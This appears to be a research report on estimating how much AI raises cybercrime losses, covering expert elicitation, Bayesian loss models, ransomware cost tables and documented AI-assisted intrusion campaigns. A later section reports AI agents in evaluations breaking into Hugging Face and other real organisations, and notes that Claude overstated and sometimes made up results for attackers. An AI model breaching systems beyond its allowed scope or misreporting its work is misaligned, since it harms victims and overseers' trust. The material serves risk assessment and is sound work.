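Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their cyber study, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the study's nine scenarios, in which groups of about ten criminals (tier OC3) break into small firms through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated each quantity assuming that attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

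For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. An expert might answer 65%, with a plausible range of 40% to 85% and 80% confidence in that range. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% interval, is meant to reduce systematic errors in how sure people say they are. Every expert had to make and explain 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten quantities.

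The experts first made estimates alone, then discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again alone. This procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It takes weeks or months, even though the team left out attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

Some quantities are only weakly related to the benchmarks used to estimate them. The team linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and stronger encryption might help a gang in negotiations. They concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which matters in other scenarios.

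Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. This could partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. It may also reflect real uncertainty about how a more capable model would affect crime.

Nobody knows the true values, so the team could not score the experts for accuracy. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as people who take disagreement into account would. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their uncertainty much better than others. Some answers were strange. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

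### From answers to a distribution of losses

The team combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows that show which ones affect the probabilities of others. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores to each quantity and from each attack step to the next. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

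P = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the benchmark score. Conditioning on the previous step is enough because the model treats every step as necessary, so an attacker who has reached one step must have completed all the earlier ones. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing a step, with chances A and B, the network uses A + B − AB. Two methods that work 40% and 50% of the time give a 70% chance.

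A computer then needs a curve for each answer. For probabilities, the team used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities, they used PERT distributions, which are beta distributions stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. With a most likely value of m, the mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

In the baseline for small-firm ransomware, the most likely number of criminal groups is 10 and the 95th percentile is 40. A PERT curve from 0 to 70 with its peak at 10 fits those two figures well, and its mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18. Expected harm depends on the mean, so an analyst who multiplied by 10 instead would understate expected harm by almost half.

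In each Monte Carlo draw, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every quantity from that expert's curves. This preserves the connections between an expert's beliefs. Suppose one expert thinks AI will quadruple both the number of attempts and the success rate, while another expects no change in either. The first expert's answers imply 16 times the baseline harm and the second's imply no change, so the average is 8.5 times the baseline. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each quantity, half the draws would combine one expert's view of attempts with the other's view of the success rate, a combination neither expert believes in, and the average would fall to 6.25 times.

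The resulting distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so it doesn't give the chance that next year's losses will exceed $1 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling rare, very large losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them intuitively when estimating an average.

### Language models in place of experts

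Human experts would have had to make thousands of estimates to cover all nine scenarios, so the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates. They gave it descriptions of five experts with different backgrounds and collected one round of estimates for each. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

The team could compare the language model's estimates with the human experts' only for small-firm ransomware. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if an estimator were 70% lower on the number of groups, the attempts per group and the loss per attack, its total would be only 2.7% of the human figure. The experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, by more than a factor of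 ten in some comparisons.

Murray and colleagues found that the language model's estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts, and they suspect the model's totals may be too low. No independent evidence shows which group is closer to the truth. The model's five personas also varied less than the human experts, perhaps because one model playing five roles doesn't provide five independent opinions.

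### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI available at the time raised expected harm above the baseline. Phishing by hobbyists (OC1) had the largest relative increase. The language model's explanations cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets.

In this study, "state of the art" means AI capability as of October 2025, which corresponds to scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The best models have since come close to solving all of Cybench. Estimated harm was higher still at the study's "saturated" level, which represents a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

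Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states (OC5) and ransomware against large firms. The reason given in the language model's output was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That might be true, but part of the decrease comes from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges can lower the mean even if the best guess rises. In the earlier example, the number of groups ranged from 0 to 70, with a peak at 10 and a mean of 18. Raising the best guess to 11 but narrowing the range to 2–20 would lower the mean to 11.

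The same problem affects the study's breakdown of which factors drive the increase. Because the factors multiply, the team measured each one's contribution by the logarithm of its ratio to the baseline. No single factor dominated across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the language model's explanations included the risk of attracting police attention and a lack of infrastructure. Success rates rose in a different set of seven scenarios, with data breaches by OC2 attackers and OC5 espionage as the exceptions.

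The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to larger targets. They found no clear signs of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large firms barely changed. For infrastructure, at the saturated level, more attackers targeted large facilities, but successful attacks increased less at large facilities than at small ones.

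Human experts estimated uplift only for the small-firm scenario. The results for the other eight scenarios, including most of the seven increases, therefore depend on one language model's estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The small-firm ransomware case

The baseline calculation begins with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with software that others supply. The team assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people. They also assumed that 40% of the groups attack firms of the relevant size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

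There was little evidence on how often a group attacks. The staff time required implied about 150 attempts a year, past successes implied 350, and the income a group would need to keep going implied 400. The team chose 200. The figure of 350 already assumes a 10% success rate, so it isn't independent of P. With a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

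As a check, the team worked out what these groups would earn in ransoms and scaled the result to all affiliates. This gave about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis traced for 2024. The check gives some support to the product of N, P and the average ransom, but many other combinations of N and P would also pass it.

The table applies the same multiplication to the language model's most likely values. Steps the team did not ask about stay at their baseline values.

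| Quantity | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files effectively | 80% | 82% | 84% |
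| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Whole attack (P)** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Loss per success (h)** | **$815,000** | **$915,000** | **$947,000** |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 269 | 586 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |

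The baseline here is $104 million because the loss per success is not rounded to $0.8 million. On these figures, AI as of October 2025 multiplies the expected loss by 2.4, and a model that saturates both benchmarks multiplies it by 5.3. On a log scale, a higher success rate accounts for 57% of the 2.4-fold increase, more groups for 21%, larger losses for 13% and more attempts per group for 8%.

In three rows, the values fall when the AI improves from the October 2025 level to the saturated one. These are the chance of running malicious code, the chance that the victim pays and the size of the ransom. The decreases have no obvious explanation, because the better model can solve every task that the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues noticed such reversals in the language model's estimates and suggest several possible causes, including errors in their own ranking of the tasks.

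Multiplying most likely values makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but Murray and colleagues point out that it is statistically unsound. For AI as of October 2025, their simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million a year, with a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For the saturated level, the most likely total is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million baseline does not show that AI makes no difference, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses.

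An analyst updating this case for a newer model would need both benchmark scores. Setting only the quantities tied to Cybench to their saturated values raises the loss from $246 million to $263 million. Nearly all the remaining increase to $555 million depends on quantities tied to BountyBench, such as the number of groups and the chance of breaking in. The rapid progress on Cybench since October 2025 is therefore weak evidence of where current models fall between the two columns.

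### Two success rates for one attack

Anterola and colleagues also multiplied separate steps to get a success rate for AT3 attackers. They borrowed the step values from the small-firm ransomware scenario:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The cyber range gave an estimate of 0.60, about seven times the other estimate of 0.084. The paper describes the two numbers as "estimates of the same quantity", calls the gap an open question, and leaves 0.084 out of its harm totals. It acknowledges that the borrowed values describe ransomware, while the range tests the takeover of a whole network.

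A more basic difference is that the borrowed values are Murray and colleagues' baseline for human criminals without useful AI, while the 0.60 is for an AI model working alone, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The borrowed chain also omits two steps from the original, exploring the network and keeping a connection to it. Including them lowers the result to the original 6.4% and widens the gap to a factor of nine.

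The chain also starts outside the network, while the range starts inside it. The chain describes a real firm that may have antivirus software and some monitoring, but the range has no active defences. Success is defined differently too, because an attack in the chain succeeds only if the criminals encrypt files in a way that backups can't undo.

| Cumulative change to the chain | Success rate | Range rate ÷ chain rate |
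|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| Use the values for saturated benchmarks | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| Start inside the network | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| Stop before encrypting files | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| Assume that nothing blocks malicious code | 0.45 | 1.3 |

Adding back the two missing steps would reduce the last figure to 0.34. Both 0.34 and 0.45 lie within the cyber-range result's 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.88, so these differences are enough to explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that they do. The uplifted values come from a language model, and Mythos Preview may not have been good enough to saturate BountyBench.

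An analyst could also run the calculation in reverse, estimating P for an attack on a small firm by multiplying the range rate of 0.60 by the chances of breaking in, running malicious code and encrypting files. With the saturated values, P is about 0.23, or between 0.10 and 0.34 if only the uncertainty in the range rate is counted. This estimate is still rough, but more defensible than using 0.60 for the whole attack.

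The choice changes the estimated harm by billions of dollars. For ransomware against larger firms, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 baseline attempts a year and a loss of $4 million per success. If AI adds 5,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.60, they cause $12 billion in additional harm. With a success rate of 0.084, they cause only $1.7 billion. But 0.084 describes attackers without AI, so it would make more sense to use it in place of the baseline success rate of 0.50. Baseline attempts would then have to rise to about 300,000 to keep the baseline harm of this pathway at $100 billion, and ten percent more attempts at a success rate of 0.60 would add $71 billion.

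### Estimating the total directly

Experts could also estimate the total loss directly instead of estimating each step. One argument for this is that multiplying factors compounds small biases, so an expert who sets each of ten factors 10% too high gets a total that is 2.6 times too high. A fixed list of steps can also make P too low, because real attackers often find a way around a step that fails. Questions about individual steps are not necessarily easier, either. For attacks that require spreading from machine to machine several times, experts in Murray and colleagues' study had to combine all those attempts into a single probability in their heads.

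Few people have experience of a total such as the world's yearly losses from one kind of ransomware, but many have seen how often antivirus software stops an intruder. Some of the separate factors can also be compared with records, and errors in different factors may partly cancel if they don't all point the same way. In the worm survey, direct estimates of damage were higher than the model's, but they also covered more than the first worm of the year.

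Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that quantitative models make it easier to identify sources of disagreement. For example, if the team had collected only totals, they would have known that the human experts' estimates differed greatly from the language model's, but not why. The separate estimates showed that the two were close on how likely each step was to succeed, but differed on quantities such as how many criminals would attack and how much damage they would do. More research on the success rates of individual steps would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

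This is a good reason to break the estimate down, but it doesn't show that the resulting totals are more accurate. Finding a disagreement also doesn't always help reduce the uncertainty much. In the cyber study, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the loss per success contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty.

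Analysts could ask an expert to estimate each step separately and also to estimate the total annual harm directly. If her separate answers multiply to $250 million a year but her direct estimate is $1 billion, at least one answer must change. She may have forgotten a way into the network when she estimated the steps, or based the total on a few famous attacks.

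## Checking estimates against recorded AI-assisted attacks

If an estimate of uplift is right, the changes it predicts should eventually appear in records of real attacks. In Murray and colleagues' small-firm ransomware case, AI as of October 2025 raises attempts from 2,000 to about 2,600 a year and successful attacks from 128 to 269. If records were complete, analysts would be very unlikely to miss a doubling of successful attacks.

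A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If 128 successes are expected in a year, chance alone could produce anything from about 106 to 150, so a 10% increase to 141 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Chance matters less for pathways with more successes, but there other causes of growth can obscure the effect of AI. Anterola and colleagues' assumptions imply 12% more successful ransomware attacks against larger firms, while complaints to the FBI about all internet crime rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, which could have had several causes.

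### Four predictions

If AI helps attackers, analysts should see more attempts, a higher success rate, less skilled attackers reaching larger targets, and less time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack.

The evidence on attempts is poor. Complaints to the FBI mostly concern fraud and rarely include failed attacks, and the FBI's 2025 count of AI-related complaints can't show a trend because it covers only one year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests watching for AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. Those signs would show that criminals are adopting AI, but not necessarily that they are attacking more people, since they may use it to do the same work in less time.

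Success rates are even harder to check, because a yearly series for P would require counting failed attacks. The best substitute is data from individual campaigns in which investigators could count both the targets and the break-ins.

Anthropic's study of accounts it banned includes a short data series on skill. The series moved in the predicted direction between 2025 and 2026, though better detection may explain some of the change.

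The fourth prediction concerns the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first exploitation, which most of the 2026 evidence about speed does not measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but that period begins when the attacker already has a way in. Epoch AI found a steep rise in disclosed vulnerabilities in April and May 2026, which does not show how soon attackers used them. Attackers also exploit some vulnerabilities before disclosure, and an analyst has to decide whether to leave these out or count them as negative delays. It therefore remains unclear whether AI has shortened the time from disclosure to exploitation.

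### What the documented campaigns show

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed counts because it can see what attackers ask its Claude models to do. It labels the attackers it tracks GTG plus a number. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers GTG-1002, which Anthropic describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its earlier *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it. Two of the 2026 campaigns in the table come from Anthropic's later report. GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking espionage operation whose members included two undergraduates.

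AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the remaining campaign. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, broke into network security devices in more than 55 countries.

| Campaign | Targeted | Entered | Human share of the work | Known loss | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | 10–20% | No figure | N |
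| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | No separate count | No percentage; people directed the operation | No total; some ransom demands above $500,000 | N; ransom part of h |
| FortiGate, January–February 2026 | No count | Over 600 devices | No percentage | No figure | N; P by type of target |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | 42 organisations | At least 14 | No percentage; one person directing AI agents | No dollar figure; 12–26 GB of data | P |
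| GTG-10007, reported September 2026 | About 50 organisations | At least 3 | No percentage; people joined in during intrusions | No figure | N; P |

GTG-1002 is mainly evidence about N. If people did 10% to 20% of the work and human labour were the only limit, the same staff could make five to ten times as many attempts. The true increase was probably smaller because the attackers had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic found were often overstated and sometimes made up.

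Even so, a few groups like this could produce the 10% increase in attempts that Anterola and colleagues assume for larger firms. If the groups behind 2.5% of attempts each made five times as many attempts, the total would rise by 10%.

Another group, GTG-50020, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, or about 7.5 a day. The ten-person ransomware group in Murray and colleagues' baseline makes 200 attempts a year, less than one per working day. But four days of attacks are a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate, especially since GTG-50020 was repeating an approach that had already worked once.

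The campaigns also allow a rough check on P. GTG-50029 entered at least 33% of its targets and GTG-10007 at least 6%. If "a handful" means three to five, GTG-1002 entered 10% to 17%. All these rates are well below 60%, the figure that Murray and colleagues assume for breaking in without AI and that Anterola and colleagues use for a whole attack with AI.

This doesn't refute either model, because Anthropic interrupted the campaigns and its counts of targets may include organisations the attackers had only begun to examine. But if N includes every organisation an attacker scans, a success rate of 0.60 is much too high.

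P also varies greatly between targets. The FortiGate attacker got in through weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet. AWS judged the attacker's own skills to be low to medium. It found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on when a target was well defended. AI helped this attacker reach many more weak targets but didn't help much against strong ones. This fits Murray and colleagues' finding of no clear shift by ransomware groups towards larger firms.

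The campaigns provide almost no evidence about h. The ransom demands in the 2025 extortion case are similar in size to the $550,000 ransom in the small-firm model, but not every demand is paid. If all 17 organisations had faced a demand for $500,000 and 30% had paid, the criminal would have collected about $2.6 million, and the victims would also have had clean-up costs.

Supply-chain attacks make the average loss harder to define. In one case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An analyst can count this as one success with a large loss or as about 200 successes with smaller losses, but has to count the baseline the same way.

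In a 2026 case, a group called GTG-20006 automated much of its work with Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The language model in Murray and colleagues' study predicted that AI would reduce the harm from espionage by leading states, partly because poor tools might slow experts down. The case is some evidence against that prediction, because a capable group would be unlikely to rely so heavily on a tool that made it less effective. It doesn't show how much AI might increase the harm.

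### The Attack Navigator study

Individual campaigns can't show a trend, so a larger set of cases is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it doesn't represent even all the accounts Anthropic banned.

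The team, all at Anthropic, summarised what each account had done and matched it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Activity also shifted somewhat from preparing attacks to working inside networks. Use of Claude to develop attack tools fell by 12%, while its use to look for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

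Guru and colleagues conclude that working across the whole attack chain is no longer limited to the most skilled attackers. The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, which they think might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The tasks people used Claude for were a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used it to spread from machine to machine had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

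This is reasonable evidence that less skilled people now attempt the later steps of an attack, but weaker evidence that AI caused a change, because the study has no comparison group from before AI. Claude itself graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which may be a poor measure when an AI does much of the technical work. Someone who asks for help with a step may also still fail at it.

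The rise in risk scores is also difficult to convert into a change in N, because the share of higher-risk accounts can rise without any increase in their number. For example, 150 higher-risk accounts make up 33% of 450 accounts and 56% of 267, so a fall in the number of low-risk accounts in the sample could in principle explain the whole change. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

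The scoring could also have contributed to the rise, because it gives more points for using agentic coding tools, which can carry out tasks on their own. Attackers who switched to these tools would score higher even if they did no more damage. However, the study found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface and those who used only coding tools, so the scoring is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

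The study is more directly useful for deciding where in the attack chain to look for uplift. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities, but only 6.5% used it to spread through a network. Help with preparation mainly saves time, which could raise N. If attackers keep shifting towards using AI inside networks, more of the effect should appear in P.

### Intrusions by AI companies' own agents

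In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

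An analyst should leave these incidents out of N because they were not misuse by attackers. They do show that abilities measured in tests can carry over to real systems, which was uncertain when the main evidence came from ranges without defenders. They don't provide a value for P, since that would require knowing how many evaluation runs had the chance to reach outside systems but failed or never tried. Few criminals could match the scale of hundreds of agents running at once.

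The Hugging Face attack also shows how hard attribution can be. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A company with only the traces on its own servers would have had much less evidence.

### Which attacks get counted

Each AI developer can see only how its own models are used. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial AI services, so no single provider could have seen the whole campaign from its own records. Nobody has a central record of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. If criminals move from Claude to an open-weight model, Anthropic will count fewer attacks even if the total number stays the same.

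Attackers can also hide by using other people's accounts. GTG-50029 ran its campaign with stolen access keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Victims often can't tell that AI was involved.

Careless attackers are easier to find. AWS could describe the FortiGate campaign in detail because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A campaign against nine Mexican government agencies was uncovered in a similar way. Researchers at the security company Gambit learned what had happened only after recovering material from the attackers' servers, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026). Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI from Anthropic and OpenAI between December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

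The amount of human work is unclear even in this well-known case. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports the basic story. It also notes that Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before, so the company had a commercial reason to seek attention.

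Selecting cases for publication introduces a bias in the other direction. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, so an attacker who asks Claude for help, fails and gives up is unlikely to appear among them. The published cases may therefore overstate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed, even though they miss the most careful attackers, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

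Also, an AI-assisted attack isn't necessarily an additional attack. Someone could have used older tools to try weak passwords on thousands of devices. If half of the recorded AI-assisted attempts would have happened anyway, an estimate of added volume should include only the other half.

### Updating an estimate from a count of cases

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to combine a prior estimate with a count of recorded cases. They multiply the prior probability of each possible value by the chance of seeing the recorded count if that value were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

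Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 baseline ransomware attempts a year against larger firms. Let q be the additional attempts due to AI as a share of that baseline. They use 10% for this pathway, while their values for other pathways run from 2% to 20%. Suppose an analyst considers 2%, 10% and 20% equally likely. Let d be the detection rate, here the chance that an AI-enabled attempt ends up in a public report that identifies the role of AI. The expected number of recorded cases is

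m = 50,000 × q × d

If each attempt is detected independently of the others, the chance of recording exactly five is e^(−m) × m⁵ / 120. With a detection rate of one in a thousand, five invented cases would change the probabilities as follows.

| Added volume (q) | AI-enabled attempts | Expected cases (m) | Chance of exactly five | Prior probability | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
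| 2% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 17.5% | 33.3% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 10 | 3.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% |

The count nearly rules out the lowest value, and the average estimate of q rises from 10.7% to 11.6%. Both results depend on the detection rate, which the analyst had to assume. The next table uses the same five cases with other detection rates. It converts q into dollars using Anterola and colleagues' success rate of 0.60 and loss of $4 million per success.

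| Detection rate (d) | Updated average of q | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 17.2% | $20.7 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.6% | $14.0 billion |
| 1 in 500 | 6.1% | $7.3 billion |
| 1 in 200 | 2.0% | $2.4 billion |

A tenfold change in the assumed detection rate changes the estimated harm almost ninefold. If the analyst considers all four rates equally likely, the updated probabilities for the three values of q are about 30%, 40% and 30%, and the average is 10.6%. The analyst then learns almost nothing about added volume from the five cases, because a few attempts with good detection would produce the same count as many attempts with poor detection.

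Real cases would be even less informative because they come in clusters. When investigators identify an attacker, they may learn about dozens of targets at once, as Anthropic did with GTG-50029. Treating those 42 targets as 42 independent detections would make the analyst far too confident. Counting campaigns would be safer, but the analyst would then also need a baseline number of campaigns.

The detection rate can also change over time. If a developer's new monitoring system doubles the share of attempts it catches, the number of recorded cases will double even if attackers do nothing differently.

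Analysts could estimate a developer's detection rate by checking how many of the cases that outsiders found independently also appear in the developer's records. The estimate would probably be too high, because developers and outside investigators are both more likely to find careless attackers. Analysts could similarly use reports to regulators to check what share of incidents police complaints cover.

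## A full calculation, from present harm to release conditions

Analysts cannot yet infer from recorded attacks how many attempts AI adds, so they have to make assumptions about that number to produce a full estimate. Anterola and colleagues publish theirs in an appendix. They start from the $500 billion baseline, add the effect of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and estimate the yearly harm for each way of releasing such a model. A reader can repeat the calculation by hand and see which inputs matter most.

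### Dividing $500 billion among ten pathways

The baseline covers two pathways in each of five attacker tiers, from low-skill attackers (AT1) to state operators (AT5).

| Tier | Pathway | Attempts per year (N) | Success rate (P) | Loss per success (h) | Baseline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Password phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 0.10 | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| AT1 | Common malware | 20 million | 0.10 | $20,000 | $40 billion |
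| AT2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | 0.17 | $250,000 | $85 billion |
| AT2 | Ransomware against small firms | 500,000 | 0.20 | $550,000 | $55 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware against larger firms | 50,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | $100 billion |
| AT3 | Data theft from larger firms | 25,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | $50 billion |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 2,500 | 0.20 | $50 million | $25 billion |
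| AT4 | Supply-chain attacks | 700 | 0.10 | $500 million | $35 billion |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 0.10 | $3 billion | $18 billion |
| AT5 | Strategic national-scale compromise | 12 | 0.10 | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| | **Total** | | | | **$500 billion** |

In business email fraud, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

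The rows add up to exactly $500 billion because Anterola and colleagues chose the values to produce that sum. If an analyst raises one row, another has to fall to keep the total the same. The large share assigned to the two lowest tiers is therefore, in their words, "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

Some rows look implausible given other evidence. Twelve strategic attacks a year with a 10% success rate would mean 1.2 successes a year at $10 billion each, slightly more than one NotPetya annually. Victims of espionage may not notice it, but the $500 billion total excludes stolen intellectual property and harm to national security anyway. The two ransomware rows imply 125,000 successful attacks a year. If 30% of those victims paid $550,000, as in Murray and colleagues' small-firm case, gangs would collect about $21 billion, roughly 25 times the $813 million in ransoms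 that Chainalysis traced for 2024.

The pathways also overlap. Criminals can use a stolen password to start a ransomware attack, so an analyst who counts both may count some harm twice. Anterola and colleagues add the rows as if they were separate and suggest that a later version use a diagram of how attacks lead to one another.

### Adding a Mythos-level model

For each pathway, they assume that AI adds attempts equal to a share q of the baseline number. The added attempts succeed at a new rate, P(AI), and the loss per success stays the same:

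AI-enabled harm = q × N × P(AI) × h

For phishing, this is 0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table assumes public access, meaning any customer can send requests to the model over the internet.

| Tier | Pathway | Added volume (q) | Added attempts | P(AI) | AI-enabled harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Password phishing and account takeover | 20% | 16 million | 0.12 | $19.2 billion |
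| AT1 | Common malware | 15% | 3 million | 0.12 | $7.2 billion |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 15% | 300,000 | 0.20 | $15.0 billion |
| AT2 | Ransomware against small firms | 10% | 50,000 | 0.30 | $8.25 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware against larger firms | 10% | 5,000 | 0.60 | $12.0 billion |
| AT3 | Data theft from larger firms | 10% | 2,500 | 0.60 | $6.0 billion |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 5% | 125 | 0.01 | $0.06 billion |
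| AT4 | Supply-chain attacks | 5% | 35 | 0.01 | $0.18 billion |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2% | 1.2 | 0.002 | $0.01 billion |
| AT5 | Strategic national-scale compromise | 2% | 0.24 | 0.001 | $0.002 billion |
| | **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Only the two values of 0.60 come from a test of an AI model, which was run on the cyber range The Last Ones. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

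The success rates in the top two tiers are far below the baseline rates because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to draw less skilled people into elite attacks, where most would fail. They also assume a Mythos-level model gives state operators little help. As a result, the top two tiers contribute only $0.25 billion. Halstead and Righetti's worm model implies $1 billion to $10 billion a year from one kind of rare, very large attack, but only if a quarter of individual professional hackers could write elite exploits with AI. An analyst who thinks a model meets that condition should not rely on the $0.25 billion estimate.

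### What drives the result

Most of the total doesn't depend on the range result. At GPT-5.5's rate of two completions in ten, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. With no completions, it is still $49.9 billion, because 73% of the central estimate comes from the two lowest tiers, which include phishing, email fraud and common malware. The Last Ones doesn't test an AI model's ability to deceive people.

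Taken literally, the $49.9 billion would apply even to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that completed an average of 1.7 of the range's 32 steps on a smaller token budget. A weaker model would probably help phishers less, but the calculation includes no test result that could lower the figure. If older public models already cause $49.9 billion in extra harm, releasing a Mythos-level model adds only the remaining $18 billion.

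The next table shows how other changes affect the total. Entries marked "new" do not appear in the paper but are calculated from its inputs.

| Change to the calculation | AI-enabled harm per year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | Published |
| Two range completions in ten | $55.9 billion | Published |
| No range completions | $49.9 billion | Published |
| Added AT3 attempts succeed at 0.084, the rate from multiplying separate steps | $52.4 billion | New |
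| Range rate at either end of its 95% interval (0.26 or 0.88) | $57.7 billion or $76.3 billion | New |
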